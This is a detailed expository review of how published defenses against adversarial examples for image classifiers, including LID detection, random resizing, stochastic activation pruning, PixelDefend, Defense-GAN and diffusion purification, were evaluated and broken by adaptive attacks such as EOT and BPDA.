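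But Guo's group also claimed more than they had measured. One of their stated aims was a defense that would still work when the attacker has information about it, and they criticized other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They also wrote that a complex, non-differentiable and perhaps random transformation is hard to attack even for someone who knows both the classifier and the transformation. The study refuted this claim about white-box attackers. Guo and colleagues hadn't tested it themselves, because they had left attacks designed for their transformations to future work. They even criticized adversarial training because the network it produces is differentiable, and so open to standard attacks. But that also makes the network's robustness easy to measure, and adversarial training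 was the approach that held up.

According to a footnote in the study, Guo's group saw the attack and told Athalye and colleagues that quilting might be stronger if the attacker didn't know the exact quilting process. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system may depend on a secret, such as a password or key, as long as the method itself can be public. A private collection of patches could serve as this key. However, an attacker could cut a million patches from the same public photographs and quilt with those, and the resulting adversarial examples might also fool the original defense. Neither group tested this case.

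### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector meant to recognize adversarial examples by how their neighbors are spread around them, rather than to repair the images. It uses a measure of how many dimensions the data seem to have near a given point.

If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them brings in four times as many neighbors. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius brings in 1,024 times as many. So in high dimensions most of a point's neighbors sit near the outer edge, all at about the same distance. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) turns this into a number:

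LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ(x) / rₖ(x) ) )⁻¹

The sum runs over the k nearest neighbors, and rᵢ(x) is the distance from x to the i-th nearest. With k = 4, neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of about 1.7. Neighbors at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5, because the first three are nearly as far away as the fourth.

Ma's group reasoned that natural images lie on surfaces with few dimensions inside the space of all possible pixel values. An adversarial example lies just off such a surface, so its neighbors should come from several surfaces and its LID should be higher. They computed distances between activations, the numbers that a layer of the network outputs, because a network may produce very different activations for two images with nearly identical pixels. For CIFAR-10, they computed 26 LID values per image, one for each stage of the network, using the 20 nearest of 100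 random normal images. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then learned from these values to separate adversarial images from normal and merely noisy ones.

The detector worked well against the attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, it scored 98.94% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 82.38% against the one-step attack. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random unaltered or noisy one. A detector trained only on one-step examples still scored 93.32% against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

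Ma and colleagues then tried to fool their own detector. They added a LID penalty to Carlini and Wagner's attack, so that it would look for an image that was close to the original, got the wrong label and had a low LID:

minimize  ‖x′ − x‖² + α · ( ℓ(x′) + LID-loss(x′) )

"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" tested its LID detector against an attack that included LID, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The full detector caught every attempt. A reduced version that used LID at only one layer stopped 95.7% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. The paper concluded that including LID in the attack did not make detection harder.

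There were two reasons to doubt this. The attack penalized LID only at the layer just before the network's final step, although the full detector used every layer. The attack also had no limit on distance, so its failure was a sign that it had got stuck.

Athalye and colleagues attributed the failure to the way LID depends on an image's nearest neighbors. LID is differentiable almost everywhere, so an attacker can compute its gradient directly. But that gradient is only valid while the list of neighbors stays the same. As the image moves, the list changes, and the direction that lowers LID for the old list can be wrong for the new one. To get a low LID, the attacker may have to move the image among a completely different set of neighbors, and the gradient contains no information about how to get there. In their tests, the images this kind of attack produced either weren't adversarial or didn't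 get past the detector.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) later pointed out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that adding the two penalties together can also make an attack use up its budget fooling either the detector or the classifier far more than necessary, while failing to fool the other.

Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The default attack stops increasing the wrong label's lead as soon as that label is slightly ahead, but they used a setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack that makes it continue until the lead reaches a chosen margin. They then tested the images on two detectors, one from Ma's group and one they had trained themselves on one-step examples. Accuracy fell to 2% at a budget of 0.015. The detector passed 97% of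 the adversarial images as benign, almost the same as the 98% of unaltered test images it passed.

A confident adversarial example may look normal partly because it lies deep inside the wrong class, surrounded by neighbors from that class. But confidence alone can't fully explain this, because in Ma's own tests the detector scored 99.78% on CIFAR-10 against an attack that always takes 50 steps and probably goes far beyond the boundary between two labels. Athalye and colleagues left open whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of particular attacks.

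A March 2018 paper by Lu, Chen and Yu, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, makes the second answer more likely. They tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples at different confidence levels, and with examples made against a different network. They reported limits in both cases and found LID ineffective in the second, where the attacker needs no access to the model or the detector.

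In the final version of their paper, from March 2018, Ma's group spelled out their objection that they had not meant LID as a defense. They wrote that their main goal was to describe the properties of adversarial examples, and that a pure defense would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. They also wrote that they had used the attacks with default settings and were leaving robust detection under different confidence levels to future work. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged the objection in their paper but replied that readers would naturally wonder whether LID could serve as a defense.

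Ma and colleagues found that common attacks with default settings produce images with a high LID, and the study doesn't dispute this. In the final version, they claim robustness only against the normal, low-confidence form of Carlini and Wagner's attack, so a high-confidence attack doesn't contradict that claim. But they had also built a detector, attacked it in a white-box setting and offered the attack's failure as evidence of robustness. It was therefore fair for others to test the detector as a defense, even if Ma and colleagues preferred not to call it one.

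## How were the randomized defenses broken, and what did the study get wrong?

Two of the seven broken defenses, random resizing and stochastic activation pruning, use randomness. Athalye and colleagues attacked both by averaging gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attack on random resizing has held up. It later turned out that the group had implemented pruning incorrectly and attacked a weaker defense.

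### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds two layers in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The first resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels a side. The second places the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. The classifier needs no retraining, and it misclassifies at most 2.7% of the normal images it got right before.

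An image with sides of s pixels fits into the frame in (331 − s + 1)² positions. That is 33² = 1,089 positions for the smallest size and 2² = 4 for the largest. Over all 32 sizes, the number of possible patterns is

33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

Xie and colleagues expected attacks with many steps to overfit to the exact network they were run against, so that a small shift or change of scale would make them fail. They tested three attackers. The first didn't know about the extra layers, the second assumed a single fixed pattern with the image in the center, and the third looked for one change that worked in 21 fixed patterns at once. The 21 patterns were five positions for each of four sizes, plus a 331-pixel image that fills the frame, which the defense never produces.

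The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 network, which Athalye and colleagues later attacked. The last column gives the network's accuracy on the 21 patterns the attacker had prepared for.

| Attack | Layers unknown | One pattern | 21 patterns | On the 21 patterns themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 0.6% |
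| Carlini and Wagner's | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% | 0.6% |

The lower two rows show the overfitting. Carlini and Wagner's attack almost always succeeded on the 21 patterns, but the network still got 62.9% of the images right when it drew new patterns. In another test the defense had only four padding patterns, and the attacker prepared for three of them. Accuracy on the fourth was 70.2%. Xie's group concluded that even a one-pixel shift gives real protection. But DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack are both designed to find the smallest change that works, so the image ends up only just on the wrong side of the boundary, and a small shift can bring it back. The one-step attack changes the image by the full amount allowed, and it did much better. The 32.8% that Athalye and colleagues quote as the result of the strongest attack in the paper comes from this crude method.

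Xie and colleagues knew that the strongest attacker would take every pattern into account, but they called this "computationally impossible" because fooling the network on thousands of patterns at once would take extremely long and might never converge. The attacker doesn't have to go through them all, though, because EOT uses a few new patterns at every step. Changes that help in most alignments are reinforced at every step and build up, while those that only help in one particular alignment are not. With 21 fixed patterns, the same alignments recur at every step, so the attack also builds up changes that only work in those alignments.

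This attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when it counted as a success only if the network got the image wrong in all ten tries. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues later reran it in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). Their appendix lists the original settings as 1,000 steps with 30 random draws each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Covering all 12,528 patterns at every step would have taken about 12.5 million gradients. Gao's group then cut the attack to 200 steps with one draw each, and it still fooled the network on every image, using at most 200 of the patterns, or less than 2%.

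The idea was available when Xie's paper came out. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, from the same month in 2017, used averaged gradients against random image transformations in networks that label every pixel of a picture. Against this attack, the transformations no longer made those networks more robust.

Xie's best system combined the random layers with the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr's group, and it kept at least 86.1% accuracy against the 21-pattern attacks. A version of it came second among 107 entries in a defense competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, with a score of 0.924. The adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The study's 0% doesn't apply to this combination. But the competition result is only weak evidence of its robustness, because every defense faced the same attacked images and nobody could tailor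 an attack to random resizing.

### Stochastic activation pruning

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) treated attacker and defender as players in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The best strategy in such games is generally random, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the paper's defense made the network random.

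Athalye and colleagues wrote that stochastic activation pruning (SAP) drops units with a probability proportional to their absolute value. This is backwards: SAP mostly drops the units with the *smallest* activations. In a layer with activations h₁, …, hₐ, it gives each unit a share of the total,

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₐ|)

and then draws r times from the layer, picking unit j with probability pⱼ each time. A unit survives if SAP draws it at least once, which happens with probability

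qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

SAP sets the other units to zero and divides each survivor by its qⱼ, so that every activation keeps its original value on average. Dhillon's group got the best results with about as many draws as there are units. This is what happens in an invented layer of four units, with the specified four draws and with twice as many:

| Activation | Share p | Kept with 4 draws | Value if kept | Kept with 8 draws |
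|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 87% | 4.6 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 76% | 3.9 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 59% | 3.4 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 34% | 2.9 | 57% |

SAP needs no retraining, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on normal images from 89.8% to 83.3%. Dhillon and colleagues mainly tested it with a one-step attack that averaged the gradient over 100 random draws. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to two brightness levels out of 256, the ordinary network's accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 72.7% with SAP.

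Athalye and colleagues say that Dhillon's group tried only this single-step attack, but the group's published paper also reports an attack with several steps and ten draws per step. SAP kept 76.7% accuracy against that attack at a budget of four brightness levels, or about 0.016. The criticism is still right in substance, because each step moved the pixels by one level and the attack stopped after as many steps as the budget had levels, which was four in this case.

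The SAP paper's own results already showed signs of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made against the undefended network reduced SAP's accuracy to 50.8% at the same budget, so the white-box attack had missed adversarial examples for about a quarter of the images. (The 50.8% seems to be the source of the 51% that RobustML lists as the paper's claim.) At a budget of two levels, the attack with two steps and ten draws left 80.2% accuracy, more than the 72.7% left by one step with 100 draws. Dhillon and colleagues noticed that the undefended network gave better adversarial examples, and attributed this to the noise and computation involved in attacking SAP directly. A single backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors. Their explanation is probably correct, but it means that the higher accuracy figures reflect the attack's noise rather than the network's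 robustness.

Athalye's group also averaged ten gradients per step, but took 500 steps. They first had to fix a numerical problem, because dividing by q made the gradients explode when q was close to zero. In a layer of 1,000 units, a unit with a hundredth of the average activation has a q of about 1%, so SAP multiplies its activation by about 100 whenever it keeps the unit. With the problem fixed, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

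The division may also explain why SAP seemed to help when other kinds of randomness didn't, a question that Dhillon's group left open. The group had tried several others, such as adding noise to the weights or activations and pruning weights at random. Of all these methods, only SAP divides by a number that depends on the image, so only SAP puts an unstable division in the path of the attacker's gradient.

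### The 2020 erratum

In October 2020, Dhillon and Carlini published a joint correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Athalye's group had built and attacked a version of SAP that differed from the original defense in two ways, both of which made their version weaker.

One error was in the number of draws, which the code had doubled. For a unit with an average activation in a large layer of a units, p is 1/a, so the chance of survival is

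as specified: q = 1 − (1 − 1/a)ᵃ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

as implemented: q = 1 − (1 − 1/a)²ᵃ ≈ 1 − 1/e² ≈ 86%

The re-implementation therefore dropped such a unit about 14% of the time instead of 37%. This made the network behave more like the undefended one, with less noisy gradients.

The other error was that the code classified each image with a single forward pass, while Dhillon's group had averaged the output over several passes. A single pass can misclassify an image through an unlucky draw, and a one-pass test counts this as a success for the attacker. *Stochastic Security* (2020), a paper on another randomized defense, had argued a few months before that the averaged output of a randomized defense is the real classifier, and that an attack succeeds only if it fools this average, estimated from enough draws.

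Dhillon and Carlini ran the old attack on a correct version of SAP, and it failed, with a targeted success rate below 50%. Examples made against the undefended model succeeded 70% of the time, the same warning sign as in the original SAP paper. They then found a new way to use BPDA, which runs the real defense forwards and a stand-in backwards, and this cut SAP's accuracy to 0.1%. BPDA suits SAP because the stand-in can leave out both the random pruning and the unstable division. SAP preserves each activation on average, so leaving them out shouldn't distort the slopes much.

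So SAP is not robust, and the study's count of seven broken defenses is still correct. But for more than two and a half years, the published evidence against SAP came from a test of a different defense. The study's diagnosis also needs revising, because Athalye and colleagues had presented averaging ten gradients per step as enough to break SAP, and it wasn't enough on the real SAP. The attack that worked used their remedy for shattered gradients. Random resizing is a better example of a defense that averaging alone can break.

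Carlini took sole responsibility for the error. The group had acknowledged on a slide in their ICML talk that they might have got something wrong. Neither of the group's two checks on its rebuilt defenses caught the mistake. One was to reproduce the original results with weak attacks, which can easily miss such an error because a weak attack may fail against both the faulty version and the real one. The other was to show the results to the defense authors. In the study's acknowledgments, members of five of the seven groups whose defenses it broke are thanked for discussing their defenses, but nobody from Dhillon's group is.

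Mistakes that weaken a rebuilt defense are especially hard to catch because testers expect the attack to succeed, and they usually look for bugs only when it fails. Testers can avoid this problem by attacking the original code and weights, but Dhillon's group had not released complete code at the time.

The correction also spread slowly. In its 2022 *Appendix*, Gao's group still took its SAP settings from the 2018 study and repeated the reversed description without mentioning the erratum. The group reports breaking SAP with one draw per step, but that result probably applies to the weaker version.

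### Does randomness at test time help at all?

Gao's group also broke defenses other than random resizing without averaging over draws at each step. They reran published attacks on five defenses, using one draw per step and, in some cases, more or smaller steps. Success rates were between 96.1% and 100%. An attack that takes hundreds of small steps already averages over the draws, because each step uses a new one. Gao and colleagues concluded that most of these defenses weren't random enough to stop even standard PGD.

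A 2019 defense called BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) added more randomness by applying a long series of random changes to each image, such as blurring, noise and shifts in color. Its developers tested it with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations as stand-ins. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and found that the attack worked better without these stand-ins. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, BaRT kept 52% accuracy against the attack with trained stand-ins, 36% when the attacker treated every slope as 1, and 25% when the attacker used exact gradients wherever they existed. One reason is that each output pixel of the stand-in networks depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop that moves pixels much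 further.

Wagner, a co-author of the 2018 study, and two colleagues then built the most robust defense of this kind they could, using only differentiable transformations. Ordinary EOT left it with 70.8% accuracy. A new attack, with a different loss function and a better way of handling noisy gradients, left it with 6.3%. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks were much closer, at 33.8% and 29.9%. Averaging can be unnecessary against a mildly random defense and far too weak against a very random one, so a defense that survives an EOT attack may still not be robust. In *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a rival defense, BaRT's accuracy falls below 10% under adaptive attack on two of the networks tested.

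Gao's group also argued that very random defenses have a more basic problem. Strong random changes make the classifier worse on normal images, so the defender retrains it to ignore them. The retrained classifier then gives the same answers as it would without the changes, so it is just as easy to fool. The group worked this out for a toy problem where the input is a single number. That number is scattered around −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker may shift it by 1. The defense adds a random number with a mean and standard deviation of 1.

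| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of these still correct under attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| The same, after retraining | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the defense seems to help until retraining and voting undo the gain. The last column, the product of the two before it, makes the defense look even worse, because the share of all inputs that survive the attack never changes with this budget. The defense seems to help only because the noisy classifier gets more inputs wrong before any attack. In experiments on real images, retraining the network on BaRT's transformations brought its accuracy on normal images above 90%, and the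 attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

Randomness can even help a persistent attacker. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one mistake. If a random classifier gets the image right with probability p each time, it gets it right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.95, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 36%. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

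Lucas and his co-authors, who include Carlini, also took three randomized defenses and made them deterministic by reusing the same random numbers for every image. Two of them were about as robust as before. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with only one. Lucas and his colleagues see this as evidence that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal. The 21-point gap between random noise and a single fixed pattern could be a real benefit of randomness, or the attack could be less effective when the noise keeps changing, and a failed attack doesn't show which explanation is right.

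Randomness can still help a defense. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, has a proof of robustness that relies on the random noise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) makes a similar distinction, arguing that adding randomness rarely helps a defense that doesn't use it in a principled way.

Researchers are still proposing randomized defenses in 2026, and some test them more carefully than others. *MOAT* (2026) brings back random resizing to defend against attacks that make an image classifier waste computing power. It argues that an attacker would need EOT, which takes much longer. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument in 2018 because a slower attack still succeeds, and Gao's 200-gradient attack suggests that the extra computation may be small anyway. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*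 (2026) evaluates a new randomized network more carefully, using an attack that needs no gradients, examples made against another network, EOT, and PGD with 10 to 100 steps. Accuracy kept falling as the number of steps rose, which the paper takes as a sign that the gradients are informative. But if accuracy is still falling at 100 steps, a longer attack would probably lower it further.

Randomness is easier to justify against black-box attackers who can see only the model's scores and have a limited number of queries, because every query they use for averaging is one they can't use to improve the image. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that an averaging attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomized defense and 70% against two others, but less often against the paper's own defense, which randomly rescales the scores. Three months later, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based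 Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reported better results than random rescaling with a defense that misleads the attacker in a fixed direction. Averaging removes random noise but not a fixed bias, though a white-box attacker could read the bias from the code and correct for it.

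## Why did one defense built on image generators fall and the other only partly?

The last two of the seven broken defenses, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, use a generative model, which is a neural network that has learned from many examples what normal images look like. The defender moves each incoming image towards images that are likely under this model, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Researchers now call this adversarial purification. The defender assumes that adversarial examples are unlike normal images, so making an image more normal should remove the attacker's changes.

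Athalye and colleagues attacked both defenses with the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the purifier's slope as 1. This broke PixelDefend, which only adjusts the image it receives. Defense-GAN replaces the image with a newly generated one, which probably makes a slope of 1 a much worse approximation. The classifier it protected still got more than half of the images right, but a better attack broke Defense-GAN the following year.

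### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image row by row and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predictions together gives a probability for the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The model was trained only on normal images, yet it gave adversarial images much lower probabilities than normal ones. Random noise also lowered the probability, though it hardly affected the classifier. To undo the attack, the defense uses a purifier, which searches for the most probable image close to the one received. On CIFAR-10, the purifier may change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels out of 256. The attacker could change each value by at most 8, so the original image is always within the purifier's range.

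Finding the most probable image in that range would take far too long, so PixelDefend uses a greedy search that fixes one value at a time. For example, if a value is 120, the purifier can choose anything from 104 to 136. If 131 is the most probable number in that range according to the PixelCNN, given the values already purified, the value becomes 131 and the purifier moves on to the next one. Choosing the most probable value at each step doesn't always produce the most probable image, and the purified images were still less probable than clean ones.

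With PixelDefend in front of an ordinary classifier, accuracy was 85% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, accuracy fell to 46% under both a one-step and a ten-step attack. It was about 80% under DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which make minimal changes that are easy to undo. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier's weights but ignored PixelDefend. Without PixelDefend, the ten-step attack was clearly stronger than the one-step attack, reducing accuracy to 0% rather than 15%. It lost that advantage when PixelDefend was added because the extra steps had been aimed at the classifier alone.

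Song and colleagues tried attacking the whole system, using a differentiable version of the purifier, and thought such an attack was impractical. The purifier chooses each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values based on the earlier ones, so backpropagation had to go through an extremely deep network. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours of computing for 100 images, the attack returned the original images unchanged. They also found that a standard gradient method couldn't do the purifier's own job of making images more probable, and usually made them less probable. Finally, they argued that a change that suits the generative model would rarely suit the classifier, or vice versa, because they had trained the two separately.

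The attack returned its input unchanged, which is poor evidence that the defense is robust. It moves each pixel by a whole brightness level according to the sign of that pixel's slope, however small the slope is, so the slopes had probably shrunk to exactly zero.

BPDA runs the purifier on the forward pass but skips its 3,072 choices on the backward pass. This works because the purified image differs from the unpurified one by at most 16 levels at any pixel, so a gradient computed at one is still useful at the other. The attack cut accuracy on a random sample of 500 test images to 9%, compared with the claimed 46%. Skipping the purifier on the forward pass as well would have given much the same attack that Song's group had already tried on the bare classifier.

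A group at DeepMind reached almost the same figure without using gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, estimated slopes by trial. Their method, SPSA, changes all the pixels at once by a small amount δ in random directions, does the same in the opposite directions, and compares the losses:

estimated slope = v · ( L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ) / 2δ

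Here v is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value. A single estimate is very noisy, so the attacker averages many. The method needs only the defended classifier's outputs, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. The defended classifier was 75% accurate on one-step examples made for the network without the defense, but only 10% accurate against this method.

Uesato and colleagues tested a slightly modified version of the defense. They replaced the greedy search with gradient descent on the image's probability, which worked once they described pixel values on a continuous scale instead of as 256 separate options. This suggests that Song's group had trouble with gradients partly because of how their PixelCNN represented pixels. Uesato's group also warned that each trial takes a lot of computation because of purification, so a longer search might have found more adversarial examples.

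Another of their experiments undermines the assumption behind purification. Song's group had also proposed using the PixelCNN as a detector that flags any image with too low a probability. On ordinary PGD examples, the DeepMind group's version caught 99.7% while wrongly flagging 1% of normal images. When they added the image's probability to the attack's objective, the detector caught none. The new images fooled the classifier and had higher probabilities than the normal images they came from. Adversarial examples had looked improbable because earlier attacks didn't optimize for probability.

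The PixelDefend paper claimed 70% accuracy for its best system, which combined purification with a classifier trained on one-step adversarial examples and left an image alone if its probability was already above a threshold. An attacker who makes an image probable enough can therefore bypass the purifier and only has to fool the classifier, which had 0% accuracy on its own against the strongest attack at this budget. Neither Athalye's group nor Uesato's attacked this combination. Athalye's group did test PixelDefend with an adversarially trained network, but it was the much stronger one from Mądry's group, and adding the purifier didn't improve its robustness.

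### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image. During training, a second network tries to tell the generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make them realistic. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the generator's closest match and classifies that instead:

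z* = the z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖²,  answer = f(G(z*))

This step is called a projection because it moves x onto the set of images the generator can produce. No formula gives z*, so the defense searches for it, normally with 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. The search can easily get stuck. With 100 steps and a single starting point, one of the classifiers got only 70% of *unaltered* MNIST digits right, compared with 98% with ten starting points.

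Samangouei and colleagues argued that the loop protects the defense because an attacker would have to backpropagate through all 200 steps. As evidence, they reported that one classifier's accuracy under a one-step white-box attack rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But the projection also reproduces normal digits poorly with only 25 steps. Another of their classifiers had just 92.7% accuracy at that setting without any attack, so much of the improvement probably came from more accurate copies of the digits.

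In their results, the attacker who knew less about the four MNIST classifiers also did better against all of them, which is a classic symptom of gradient masking. At the same budget and settings, the white-box one-step attack left the classifiers with between 95.6% and 98.9% accuracy, while a black-box attacker, who had trained a substitute network from 150 images and some synthetic ones, left them with between 88.4% and 93.6%.

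Athalye's group first tried to avoid the loop by searching directly among the generator's outputs:

minimize over z:  ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

This is the formula for Carlini and Wagner's attack with G(z) in place of x′. The search starts from the generator's closest match to the original digit and needs gradients only through the generator and the classifier. The attack found an adversarial example for every image. The mean distortion was 0.0027 per pixel (a total distance of about 2.1), compared with 0.0019 per pixel (about 1.45) for a classifier with no defense.

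A generator trained on digits can produce digits that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect projector would return these images unchanged, because they are already among the generator's outputs. Even a perfect Defense-GAN would therefore be vulnerable, and would only force the attacker to make changes about 1.5 times as large.

However, the attack failed on the real Defense-GAN, although the first version of the study had counted the defense as fully broken. Given one of these adversarial images, the search for z* ends at a slightly different z, and the classifier labels the resulting image correctly. This inaccuracy protects the system, though nobody designed it to. As in the tests of random resizing, minimal changes probably leave the image so close to the boundary between two labels that a small error moves it back to the correct side.

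The group then used BPDA on the real projection, as it had on PixelDefend. This left the defense with 55% accuracy. The successful attacks had a distortion of at most 0.0051 per pixel, or a total distance of 4.0.

Treating the slope as 1 works better against PixelDefend than against Defense-GAN because the two purifiers handle small changes differently. Near the generator's outputs, an accurate Defense-GAN projection keeps only the part of a change that leads to another image the generator could produce. The list z is much shorter than the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image, so the projection removes most possible changes. An attacker who assumes that every change passes through will use much of the allowed perturbation on changes that have no effect.

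### Was the remaining 55% real robustness?

Carlini presented Defense-GAN as an open challenge in the group's 2018 ICML talk. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues met that challenge in a July 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They had devised nearly the same attack on the generator's outputs at about the same time as Athalye's group, and had run into the same obstacle. When they tried it on a face classifier, none of the images fooled the full system.

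Their solution was to allow for the projection's error in advance. The attacker still searches among the generator's outputs, but adds random noise to each candidate and looks for one that the classifier gets wrong on average:

maximize over z:  E[ loss( G(z) + σ · u ) ],  with ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here u is a random direction of length 1, and σ sets how far off the projection might be. The attack averages over 100 random directions at every step. This is EOT again, with noise in place of random resizing. It pushes the image far enough past the decision boundary that the image is still misclassified when the projection is slightly wrong.

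Jalal and colleagues cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% on the full MNIST test set. They used the same defense settings as Athalye's group and kept every image within the 0.0051 limit, so the 55% had come from too weak a search.

Athalye's group had run the projection for 20,000 steps instead of the original 200, which may have weakened the defense. Samangouei's group had already noticed that too many steps can reproduce some of the attacker's changes. Jalal's group therefore repeated the attack with the original 200 steps and ten starting points, and accuracy fell from over 95% to 5%. The 5% figure may be slightly too low, because a short projection gives quite different results from one run to the next, and the attack tried several values of σ for each image, which gave it more chances to succeed by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

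The result leaves open whether Defense-GAN helps at smaller distances. A total distance of 4.0 is large for MNIST, where an undefended classifier fails at 1.45 on average, and Jalal's group used limits of 1.5 and 2.5 to test its own adversarially trained network. The attack on a perfect projector suggests that the projection may still force an attacker to make somewhat larger changes. That would be a far smaller benefit than Samangouei's group claimed, which was over 95% accuracy against an attack with no distance limit.

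### Purification with diffusion models

Purification became popular again when image generators improved. *DiffAttack* (2023) traces the line from Defense-GAN and PixelDefend through energy-based models to diffusion models, the kind of generator behind many modern image tools. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To purify an image, the defender adds noise and lets the model take it out again. In its simplest form, the noisy image is

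x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. The attacker's changes shrink along with the rest of the image while the noise grows, so a noisy adversarial image becomes hard to tell from a noisy normal one. The amount has to be right, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains: too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, and too much destroys what the picture shows.

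*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known defense of this kind. It kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, about the same as the 2018 study's budget of 0.031. DiffPure's developers had tested it with adaptive attacks, but they faced the problem that had stopped Song's group. Backpropagation normally stores every intermediate step, and a diffusion purifier takes too many steps to fit in a graphics processor's memory. The developers instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. They called the result the full gradient, but later researchers consider it only an approximation.

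Better attacks soon brought the figure down. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* found that PGD with averaged gradients succeeded more often than AutoAttack, the standard package of attacks that DiffPure's developers had relied on. DiffAttack added a second objective to interfere with the purifier's intermediate steps, and lowered the figure to a reported 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) then computed exact gradients with gradient checkpointing, in which the attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each purification step and recomputes everything else while working backward through the steps. With 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 45.83% or 41.21%, depending on the procedure for removing the noise.

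Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, made the most thorough comparison. They also used checkpointing, which keeps memory use constant and roughly doubles the computing time. For each attacked image, they averaged the classifier's output over 50 fresh purifications, so that one unlucky draw could not count as a successful attack. When they checked an earlier attack, DiffAttack, in the same way, DiffPure's accuracy against it rose from the published 46.88% to 61.57%.

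| Test of DiffPure | Gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* | Approximate, with an added objective | 46.88% (61.57% when rechecked) |
| *ADBM* | Exact | 41.21% or 45.83% |
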